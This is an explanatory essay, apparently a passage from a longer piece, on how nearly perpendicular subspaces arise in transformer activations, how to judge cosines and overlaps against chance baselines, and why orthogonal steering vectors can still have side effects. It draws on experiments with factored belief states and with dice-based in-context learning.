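# Orthogonal subspaces in transformer representations and what they imply for steering

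## Directions, subspaces and how steering uses them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode, and many of their studies report that different kinds of information occupy different, nearly perpendicular parts of the space these lists belong to. Engineers can change a model's behaviour by altering the numbers while the model runs, which is called "steering". If the part that encodes refusal, for example, is perpendicular to everything else, it should be possible to turn refusal up or down and leave the rest alone. Whether that follows depends on how easily right angles arise by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, and on what steering does to a model.

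### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, which is a list of numbers learned in training. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) describes how these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the others. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is that token's activation. The number of entries in it, d, is the same at every layer. It is 768 in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. An activation is also a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so activations have lengths and angles between them.

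Each attention block (which moves information between tokens) and each feed-forward block (which works on one token at a time) computes a vector and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes this as a series of additive writes. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream is therefore using the same operation as the layers. Many experimenters examine only the last token of a prompt because its activation can draw on all the tokens before it, as *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) explains.

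### Concepts as directions

A direction is a line through activation space, usually specified by a vector of length one. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions. Two distinct directions span a plane, and adding further independent directions gives larger subspaces, up to the whole space.

In its simplest form, the linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as a sum. If several features of the input are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and each has its own direction w, the activation is

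h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

With word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as we would expect if royalty and gender each had a direction of this kind.

The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Against the strong version, they cite the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. The weak version is consistent with this example but hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failing feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues recommend stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts at a time. The same caution applies to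 angles between features. Lei and Cooper found that in Llama models, attributes of the chemical elements, such as atomic number and group, overlap in the middle layers and separate in the later ones, so features that are orthogonal at one layer may not be at another.

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more than 4,096 things. Superposition is the proposal that it stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are almost but not exactly perpendicular. In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones with some overlap. This overlap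 causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint traces of others, but interference stays low because rare features are seldom active together. Superposition is still a conjecture for large models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, places it among the field's core hypotheses.

Superposition gave researchers reason to expect near-orthogonality before anyone measured the angle between, for example, the directions for refusal and flattery. Millions of directions in a few thousand dimensions cannot all be exactly perpendicular, but that doesn't mean they are nearly so, since they might also bunch together. *Representational Capacity* (2026) nevertheless treats near-orthogonality as a necessity, because researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions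 than that. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives a reason to expect some bunching, drawing on an older literature in which related concepts overlap because they are related. The side effects of steering should be small and patternless if overlaps come from random crowding, but systematic if they come from shared meaning, in which case one could perhaps guess them from the concepts involved.

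### Measuring angles

The standard measure of the angle between two vectors is its cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Stretching either vector doesn't change the cosine. Other inner products would give other angles. Researchers disagree about which inner product suits language models and about whether concepts are closer to perpendicular than they would be by chance.

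Two subspaces have one principal angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only lines perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. For example, the floor of a room and one of its walls share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0°, and the second is 90°. They are not orthogonal as subspaces, even though we normally call the wall perpendicular to the floor, because orthogonality requires every line in one subspace to be perpendicular to every line in the other.

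To compute the angles, take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans each subspace and put them in the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_B. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes) are the cosines of the principal angles. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, condense them into a single score:

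overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²) / k

where σ₁ to σₖ are the singular values and k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The score is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. The floor and the wall score 0.5. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) applies the same formula to the subspaces of behaviours in language models. Overlaps average squared cosines, so they look smaller than cosines do: two single directions with a cosine of 0.1 have an overlap of 0.01.

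### What chance alone produces

Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, unlike two random arrows on a sheet of paper, which can make any angle. To see how close, we can rotate the coordinates so that one of two unit vectors lies along the first axis, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) does by making it the "north pole". The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the average cosine is zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

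For d = 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the full distribution, which is very nearly normal beyond a few dimensions. About 99.9% of random pairs therefore have a cosine within ±0.05, or an angle between 87° and 93°. In a model of this width, a cosine of 0.03 between a refusal vector and a sycophancy vector is within the range expected for two random vectors.

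Cai and colleagues also showed that when the logarithm of the number of random vectors is small relative to the number of dimensions, the angle between even the least perpendicular pair tends towards 90°. Large sets of vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular without being constructed that way. For example, 20,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions form about 200 million pairs, and the expected number of pairs with a cosine outside ±0.1 is only about 0.03.

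The baseline for subspaces follows from the one for vectors. The overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces is the sum of the squared cosines between each basis vector of one and each basis vector of the other, divided by k. The sum has k² terms that average 1/d each, so the mean overlap of two random subspaces is k/d. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the same figure. If the subspaces differ in dimension, the larger dimension replaces k in k/d. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) simulated random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions and got a mean principal angle of 88.7°, which is nearly orthogonal.

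A small overlap may thus mean nothing, and a large one may not mean much either, because almost any consistent difference between two sets of texts would produce far more overlap than random subspaces have. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted four-dimensional subspaces from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. Each subspace captured the difference between a reckless and a careful speaker in one subject area. Random subspaces of this size would have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, which is 657 times as much, but subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped across areas at 0.801. Comparing the persona subspace with another meaningful subspace is therefore more informative than comparing it with random ones. The shared persona subspace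 overlapped the shared style subspace at 0.182, so about 82% of it lies outside the style subspace, yet the overlap is over a hundred times the random value. Nadaf concludes that the two are distinct but not orthogonal, which seems right.

All these baselines assume that vectors are equally likely to point anywhere, and real activations are not. For one thing, they share a common offset. Luisto computed the cosines between the starting vectors of different tokens and found an average of 0.27 in the small GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, where random vectors would average zero. Further up the residual stream, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found average cosines above zero in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and lower ones in Llama-2. Subtracting the average activation removes the offset. What remains is that activations vary a great deal along a few directions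 and very little along most of the others. The participation ratio measures how many directions are effectively in use:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal axes. PR ranges from 1, when a single axis carries all the variance, to d, when all the variances are equal. For two independent, zero-mean vectors with these variances, the squared inner product averages λ₁² + … + λ_d², and the squared length of each vector averages λ₁ + … + λ_d. Their squared cosine is therefore typically about 1/PR, and the standard deviation of their cosine is about 1/√PR, so PR can replace d in the chance baseline.

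The correction can be large. In a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions, Oskin measured participation ratios of around 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last layer. The table gives the baseline for two common widths and for two effective dimensions of roughly that size.

| Actual or effective dimension | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range that holds 99.9% of random pairs | Mean overlap of two random 4-dimensional subspaces |
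|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.05 | 0.001 |
| 768 | 0.036 | ±0.12 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.14 | ±0.45 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.32 | ±0.85 | 0.4 |

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a milder case in a larger model. The vectors that a given layer of Llama adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between neighbouring layers' contributions on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the textbook value. The same rule can be used in reverse to infer a dimension from the spread of cosines, as *ABID* (2020) does for data in general. A spread of 0.033 corresponds to roughly 900 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero using the textbook value, but it is only three from the mean using the measured value.

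Uneven filling makes a moderate cosine less informative and a cosine very close to zero more informative. At an effective dimension of 50, a cosine of 0.3 between two steering vectors is unremarkable and no sign of a shared mechanism. Only about 11% of random pairs fall within ±0.02 of zero in 50 dimensions, compared with about 80% in 4,096. The participation ratio is a rough measure, since a single direction with half of the variance holds it below 4 however the rest is distributed. Oskin warns that angles near 90° in high dimensions are easy to over-interpret and compares each measurement with a baseline built for that measurement. For steering vectors, this might mean shuffling the labels on the example texts, recomputing the vectors and measuring the cosines between them.

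### Adding a vector and projecting one out

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, define it as

v = (mean activation on texts that show the concept) − (mean activation on texts that do not)

and compute it from 72 texts of each kind. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, including the shared offset. It keeps everything that differs between them, wanted or not. If the refusals in the first set are also shorter than the answers in the second, then brevity ends up in the refusal vector.

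The usual way to steer is to add the vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale v to length one, multiply it by a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and add it at every token of the prompt and of the answer. The other common operation is to project the direction out. For a v of length one,

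h′ = h − (h · v)v

which leaves an activation with no component along v at all. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Projection removes only what is there, which may be a lot for one token and nothing for the next.

Both operations change h only along v. If w is perpendicular to v, then w · h′ = w · h, so anything the model stores along w is unchanged. This is a reason to expect steering along orthogonal directions to avoid side effects. The argument is correct at the layer where the intervention takes place, but the model's behaviour also depends on all the later layers.

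To see what those layers do with the change, let s_B(h) be the score of some behaviour B, for instance a rating of how sycophantic the answer is, as a function of the activation at the steered layer. Let g_B be the gradient of that score, the vector whose coordinates are the slopes of s_B along each coordinate of h. It points in the direction in which a small change of the activation raises B fastest, so it is B's readout direction. For small α,

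s_B(h + αv) = s_B(h) + α g_B · v + (terms in α² and higher)

and the change in the score is, to first order, α g_B · v. For projection the same reasoning gives −(h · v)(g_B · v).

If v is v_A, the steering vector for another behaviour, A, then the side effect on B is α g_B · v_A. This formula does not contain B's own steering vector, v_B, so the angle between v_A and v_B determines whether there is a side effect only if g_B points along v_B. Computing v_B as a difference in means does not ensure this, because that difference depends on where the activations of two sets of texts lie, while the readout direction g_B depends on how the rest of the network responds when the activations change.

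A two-dimensional example shows that perpendicular steering vectors can still have large side effects. Let the steering vectors be v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and let the readout directions be g_A = (0.8, −0.6) and g_B = (0.6, 0.8). Adding v_A raises A by 0.8 and B by 0.6. Adding v_B raises B by 0.8 and lowers A by 0.6. The side effects are three quarters the size of the intended effects, and they have opposite signs. The cosine between the steering vectors cannot predict this difference because, as Ong and colleagues point out, cosine is symmetric, while the effect of steering A on B can differ from the effect of steering B on A.

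Steering can also change one feature without changing another when their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose a model represents two features along w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. The activation's inner product with (1, −0.58) gives the strength of the first feature alone, and its inner product with (0, 1.15) gives the strength of the second alone. If the rest of the network reads the features this way, adding w₁ changes only the first.

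The formula is a linear approximation. The gradient varies across prompts and tokens, and a strong enough push moves the activations outside the region where the approximation holds. The approximation seems to work well enough for average scores. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line at steering strengths that left the text intact.

### Perpendicular, independent, separately steerable

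Studies of orthogonal representations tend to conflate claims that need different evidence. The claim that two representations are perpendicular is about recorded activations, and an angle or an overlap can support it when compared with a suitable chance baseline.

Two subspaces work independently if the later layers use the information in one the same way whatever the other contains, and the angle between them cannot establish this. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information that forms in an activation and information that the model goes on to use. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can detect information that has formed, but only an intervention can reveal whether the model uses it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the subspaces are perpendicular, since Shai and colleagues note that linear readouts can be accurate when subspaces overlap.

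To say that a vector v_A steers behaviour A without changing behaviour B is to say that g_B · v_A is close to zero across the relevant prompts and steering strengths. This can fail even when the model handles the two behaviours independently, because the example texts used to compute a difference-in-means vector for A may also differ in B. To test whether each behaviour can be steered without changing the other, one has to steer A and measure B, then steer B and measure A.

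## Five hidden factors in a small transformer

Nobody knows in advance which parts a language model's activations should have, so perpendicular subspaces may reflect the researcher's choice of examples as much as the model. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences they had built from five separate parts. They could calculate beforehand how many subspaces to expect, how many dimensions each should have and what pattern the activations should form inside it.

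### The training data

Five random processes, called factors, run side by side. Three are copies of Mess3, a process with three hidden states that emits one of three symbols at every step. In the main experiment, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. Mess3 then emits the symbol matching its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The remaining two factors are copies of the Bloch Walk, which emits one of four symbols. No finite set of hidden states can generate its sequences, but a single qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) can, and three numbers are enough to describe the qubit's state at any moment.

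The generator merges the five symbols from each step into one token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations, so the transformer receives a string of numbers between 0 and 431, preceded by a token that marks the start. Tokens 3 and 4 differ in only one of their five symbols, while tokens 4 and 400 differ in three, but nothing in the input indicates this. The main model has four layers with three attention heads each, and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. It was trained only to predict the next token.

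### Joint and factored beliefs

A model that sees only tokens cannot observe the hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each state and revises it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. For one Mess3 factor, the probabilities start at ⅓ each. After the symbol 0 they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A second 0 moves them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, whereas a 1 at that point would move them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. Such a list is a predictive vector. It contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so two histories with the same predictive vector are interchangeable. The general update is

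η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

where η is the predictive vector written as a row, x is the symbol just seen, and each entry of the matrix Tₓ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, rescales the result so that it sums to one. The Bloch Walk follows the same kind of rule, although its three numbers are not probabilities and the rescaling fixes the first of them at 1. Three numbers with one constraint leave two free in either case. The vectors of a Mess3 factor all lie in a triangle, and those of a Bloch Walk lie in a disc.

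*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on a single process of this sort compute these vectors and represent them linearly in the residual stream. With five factors, a transformer could store the vectors in either of two forms. The joint form has one entry for every combination of the factors' states, or 3⁵ = 243 entries, which vary in 242 dimensions because they must sum to one. The factored form stores five separate predictive vectors with two free dimensions each, or ten in total. With fifty three-state factors, the joint form would need about 7 × 10²³ dimensions and the factored form 100.

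The joint form generally contains more information. For example, two factors might each have two equally likely states. If the factors are unrelated, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. If the factors always match, two combinations have a probability of 0.5 each and the others have a probability of 0. The two separate beliefs are the same in both cases, so a model that stored only those beliefs could not distinguish the cases.

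When the factors are independent, nothing is lost, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives back the joint one. If one factor is in a certain state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, then both are with probability 0.28. This has to remain true after every token, and it does if the update matrix for each token is itself a product of one matrix per factor:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

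The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector or matrix by every entry of the other. The left side applies a joint update to the joint belief, while the right side updates each factor's belief separately, and the result is again a product. The rescaling splits up in the same way. The factors are then conditionally independent given the tokens so far. They can still influence one another, as long as the tokens are enough to determine which influence took place.

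Shai and colleagues predict that transformers will use the factored form and put each factor in its own subspace, with all the subspaces orthogonal. They call this the factored world hypothesis. The argument about lost information supports the factored form better than it supports orthogonality. Ten linearly independent directions can hold five two-dimensional beliefs in subspaces at almost any angle to one another, so orthogonality needs another explanation.

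Normalisation may be one reason the subspaces are orthogonal. Like most current language models, these transformers use a "pre-norm" design, in which each block rescales the activation to a standard length before processing it. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that attention cannot then depend on one subspace independently of the others unless the model learns a strict orthogonal structure. If two subspaces are not perpendicular, the activation's length depends on how their contents line up, so the rescaling makes that alignment affect everything the block receives. Orthogonality would therefore be useful to the model, but Shai and colleagues do not test whether normalisation causes it.

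### From linear readouts to right angles

The first analysis was a linear regression from the activations after the last layer to the true predictive vectors. It recovered all five factors' geometries, and the errors shrank during training along with the prediction loss. But this is limited evidence that the model learned to represent the factors separately. Each factor's belief is a sum of entries of the joint belief, so a regression would also succeed on a model that used the joint form. Even an untrained network's activations carry information about recent tokens, from which a regression can partly reconstruct the beliefs. In a related experiment on two Mess3 processes, a trained model's activations explained about 98.5% of the variance of the true vectors, and an untrained model's explained 45% (Ray, Riechers and Shai, *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, 2026).

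The number of dimensions separates the two hypotheses better. Before training, it took about 100 principal components (perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along them) to account for 95% of the variance. The number fell below ten early in training, then rose and settled at 11, one more than the factored form predicts. The joint form would need 136 components, more than the main model has dimensions. This result alone could mean that the model used the factored form only because the joint form did not fit. Shai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with residual streams of up to 480 dimensions, where the joint form would fit, and the models still used the factored one.

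A total of 11 dimensions does not reveal how the factors share them. To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues used a procedure they call vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four factors and generate many different sequences for the fifth.
2. Record the activations and subtract their average, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors.
3. Repeat this for many choices of the fixed sequences and pool the results.
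4. Take the top principal components of the pooled activations as the fifth factor's subspace.

The subtraction works cleanly if the factors' contributions are additive. If they interact, the varied factor's activations will differ between fixed backgrounds, and the pooled set will probably span more than the two dimensions a single factor should need.

The vary-one data allow two tests. One compares the sum of the factors' separate dimensions with the number of dimensions that all the vary-one data occupy together, again counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. In an untrained network, each factor spread over about as many dimensions as all five did together, so the sum was several times the combined number. After training, the sum was 14 and the data together occupied 12 dimensions. The 14 consisted of four dimensions for each of two factors, apparently the Bloch Walks,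 and two for each of the other three.

Shai and colleagues mistakenly treat additive dimensions as equivalent to orthogonality. Dimensions add whenever two subspaces meet only at the origin, as two lines 30° apart do. The 95% threshold makes the test a little stricter, because two nearly parallel lines count as one dimension. But if the data vary equally along both lines, they count as two once they are about 26° apart. The agreement between 14 and 12 therefore shows that the factors share few directions, but it cannot show that they are perpendicular.

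Evidence that the subspaces are orthogonal has to come from their pairwise overlaps, which were substantial for all ten pairs of factors at the start of training. The overlaps fell markedly during training, but only for each factor's first two principal components, which is the number of dimensions each predictive vector needs. Later components carried little variance. As a further check, Shai and colleagues projected activations from ordinary sequences, in which all five factors vary, onto a factor's plane and could still recover most of that factor's geometry. So the planes are not an artefact of freezing the other factors.

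The five planes in the trained model are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular by chance. Their final overlaps are one or two hundredths, whereas two random planes in 12 dimensions, about the number that the model's activations occupy, overlap by 0.17 on average. In the full 120 dimensions, such low overlaps would be unremarkable, because two random planes there have an average overlap of 2/120, or 0.017, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. Training produced the low overlaps. In the untrained networks, the planes overlapped far more than random ones, probably because every factor's activations varied most along the same few directions.

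Factoring begins in the token embeddings, the trained starting vectors that the model looks up before the first layer. These embeddings have about 12 significant dimensions, and different pairs of dimensions sort the 432 tokens by different symbols. Twelve dimensions would be expected if the model placed the symbols of each factor at the corners of a regular figure. Three of the factors have three symbols each, which form a triangle and need two dimensions, and the other two have four symbols each, which form a tetrahedron and need three, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. This arrangement may also explain why the Bloch Walks take up more than two dimensions later on, since the residual stream could still be carrying the identity of the latest symbol alongside the belief.

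A similar experiment showed more overlap between factors. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a three-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, again merged into 432 tokens. For each factor, Levinson looked for the principal components of the layer-1 activations that displayed it best. Each of these views also separated the symbols of at least one other factor, and one plane separated the symbols of three factors. Levinson concludes that the residual stream encodes several factors along the same directions.

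The two results seem compatible, though it is hard to be sure. Principal components are chosen by how much variance they capture, regardless of which factor it comes from. If two perpendicular planes carry similar amounts of variance, the components can easily mix the two, and both factors will then show up in the same view. Levinson also looked at an earlier layer, and at a model that had only partly learned its task (it predicted 7.1% of tokens correctly, against 0.2% for guessing). Running the vary-one analysis on Levinson's model would help settle whether the results are compatible. Shai and colleagues found the clean planes in their model when they knew the factors and could vary them one at a time. Levinson's method, which groups directions without using information about the factors, explained 61% of the variance of the true vectors on average, from 31% for one Mess3 process to 89%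 for another. It is also meant for language models, where nobody can vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Noise, dependence and recurrent networks

To see what models do when the factored form loses information, Shai and colleagues added a noisy channel that replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. They trained models at eight noise levels between 0 and 0.5. The noise makes the factors dependent in a way that five separate beliefs cannot fully record. If a token contains a very surprising symbol for the first factor, it is more likely to be a random replacement, so a good predictor should also put less trust in the other four symbols.

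At every noise level, the models' representations first fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later expanded slowly as further training recovered the lost accuracy. Up to ε = 0.05, the final distribution of variance differed only slightly from the noiseless case. From 0.1 upwards, the models used more dimensions, but even at 0.5 their representations looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

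Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for factored solutions even when they are less accurate. They make this claim in one of the two abstracts listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but in the other they describe only the gradual expansion. The more modest wording seems safer. Networks often learn the simplest useful regularities first, and the separate factors are probably the simplest ones in these data, so a general tendency to start simple would produce the same curve. Also, the evidence from the noisy runs is a count of dimensions, and five planes would occupy the ten dimensions seen early in training whether they were perpendicular or slanted.

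Another experiment connected the five processes in a chain rather than through noise, with the symbol from one factor selecting the settings of the next. Because every token reveals all five symbols, an observer always knows which settings were in force, so the factored form remains lossless. As predicted, the model again used ten dimensions, and a regression recovered each factor's geometry. This result bears on how widely the hypothesis applies, since real-world factors are seldom fully independent. The vary-one analysis is limited here because it cannot hold later factors fixed while an earlier one changes them. For such cases, Shai and colleagues define a factor's subspace by the regression weights that predict it.

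A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running memory, matched the transformers when it had 32 dimensions, needing about ten components to explain 95% of the variance. With 64 dimensions it needed about 16, and the sharp cut-off between used and unused dimensions disappeared. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, had no sharp cut-off even with 32 dimensions. All the recurrent networks stayed far below the 136 components of the joint form, including a simple one with 256 dimensions, which had room for them. The use of a compact, factored form therefore seems fairly general, but how precisely transformers reach it may depend on their architecture or training.

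Ray and colleagues found that the predicted low-dimensional geometry appeared most clearly when the network's weights started small. They also point out that a slightly different encoding of the same beliefs would use equally few dimensions. A model can therefore predict well without arranging its activations as the theory describes.

### Why a factor's own vectors are not orthogonal

Vectors within one factor's plane are generally not orthogonal to each other. This is intended, because the angle between two vectors carries information. A Mess3 factor can produce infinitely many predictive vectors, all in a single triangle. The triangle's three corners, where the observer is certain of the hidden state, are 120° apart as seen from its centre. Two histories that leave the observer with similar beliefs give vectors that lie close together, and they also lead to similar predictions because beliefs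 determine predictions.

Under superposition, by contrast, overlaps come from a shortage of dimensions and should disappear when there are enough. Shai and colleagues argue that their results contradict this assumption, and the wide models support this. With 480 dimensions, these models could have given each of the 15 corner states or coordinates its own direction, but they still confined the five factors to roughly ten dimensions.

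Steering can therefore change only some quantities independently. Pushing a Mess3 belief towards one corner of its triangle raises the probability of that state and lowers the other two, each by half as much. No vector can avoid this trade-off, because the probabilities must sum to one. If refusing, complying and asking for clarification were three outcomes of a single factor in a language model, they would trade off in the same way, however cleanly that factor was separated from the others.

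Ray and colleagues describe a related kind of coupling between whole subspaces. In the five-factor data, every factor is active at every step. Much real text is different, because a document comes from a forum or an instruction manual, and the reader has to work out which. Their artificial version chose one of two Mess3 processes at the start of each sequence and kept to it. The best predictor then has to track the state within each process and the probability that each process is the active one:

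η = (w₁η₁, w₂η₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs within the two processes, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the processes. As evidence for the first process accumulates, its triangle grows and the other shrinks towards zero. The trained transformer's activations followed this pattern. In the theoretical geometry, the two processes occupy separate coordinates, so their subspaces are perpendicular, but their contents are not independent. An intervention that raised w₁ without lowering w₂ would produce an activation that doesn't correspond to any possible belief.

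### Steering and shared attention heads

Shai and colleagues suggest that orthogonal subspaces show which behaviours can be tuned independently and allow "rather surgical interventions". They also see a hint of why fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) can change a behaviour in unrelated contexts, since the training might alter a subspace that many contexts use. They report no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, in which they changed an activation and measured the effect. They infer the suggestion about surgical interventions from recorded activations and cite another group's work in support.

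These models would be good for testing steering, because the correct result is known. One could shift the first factor's belief by adding a vector in its plane, then sum the model's 432 token probabilities by symbol to get its prediction for each factor's next symbol. The prediction for the first factor should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives, and the other four should stay the same.

I would be wrong to assume that they would stay exactly.

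Normalisation alone could slightly affect the representations of the other four factors. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The new length is √125, or about 11.2, so the next normalisation layer shrinks the original activation by about 11%. The contents of the other subspaces keep their proportions, but the shrinkage might look like a slight loss of confidence about those four factors. A trained model may compensate for this within its normal range of activations, but a strong steering vector can push activations beyond that range.

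The layers between the intervention and the output are a larger uncertainty. A 2026 follow-up, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, examines part of what they do. It tests whether separate attention heads handle the separate factors in transformers trained on the same kind of factored data. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, called its attention pattern, and uses them to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of those tokens' activations. The heads' outputs then add together in the residual stream. Since the factors are independent and occupy orthogonal subspaces, one might expect each factor to have its own head or group of heads.

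The study found that this does not have to happen. A correct update for a factor depends only on the total that all the heads deliver to its subspace, and the heads can split that total in many ways. For example, suppose that the correct update gives the previous token a weight of 0.5 for the first factor and 0.2 for the second. Two heads can produce both updates exactly even if they attend to that token with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, neither of which is right for either factor. The first factor's subspace receives 0.8 of the first head's output and 0.2 of the second's, which makes 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5. The second factor's subspace receives 0.2 and 0.8, which makes 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2.

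In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some handled several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the generator, which is roughly how quickly each process forgets its past. In Shai and colleagues' data, the influence of a Mess3 factor's current state shrinks to 0.55 of its size with each step, and that of a Bloch Walk to 0.1. The three Mess3 factors forget at the same rate, so they could presumably share one attention pattern. The researchers introduce "effective subspace attention" to recover the separate updates from shared heads. This number combines the heads' attention patterns with what each head carries into a given subspace.

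Working on subspaces is therefore a better way to change one factor alone than working on heads. Switching off a head shared by several factors would disturb all of them, even though their subspaces are perpendicular. Adding a vector within one factor's subspace avoids that problem as long as the attention patterns do not depend on that factor. If they do, steering it will change which tokens a shared head draws on, and therefore what information reaches the other factors.

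## Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in separate subspaces

Every sequence in the five-factor experiments came from the same five processes, but a language model's task changes with nearly every prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model can recognise a task that was common in its training data. If the prompt pairs each word with an arbitrary code, the model has to work out the rule from the examples. Both are in-context learning, because the model's weights don't change. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) ask in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* how one model can do both and whether the two abilities use different parts of activation space.

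### Recognising a die and learning a new one

Their simplest experiment uses biased dice. Each die has its own six probabilities, drawn uniformly from all possible combinations. For each training sequence, the researchers pick one die from a fixed set and roll it 128 times. A transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions learns to predict each roll from the previous ones, with no label identifying the die.

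If the model has memorised the training dice, it can predict by retrieval. It computes the probability of each die given the rolls, then averages the dice's predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there are two equally common dice. Die A lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, and die B is fair. A six makes die A three times as likely as die B, because ½ is three times ⅙. Another six raises the odds to nine to one, and a two then lowers them to 5.4 to one.

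The model can also predict by counting, which works for dice it has never seen. If a face has come up n times in t rolls, its estimated probability is (n + 1)/(t + 6). This is the Bayesian answer when every possible die is equally likely in advance.

| Rolls so far | Probability of die A | Chance of a six next, by retrieval | Chance of a six next, by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
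| 6 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 6, 6 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

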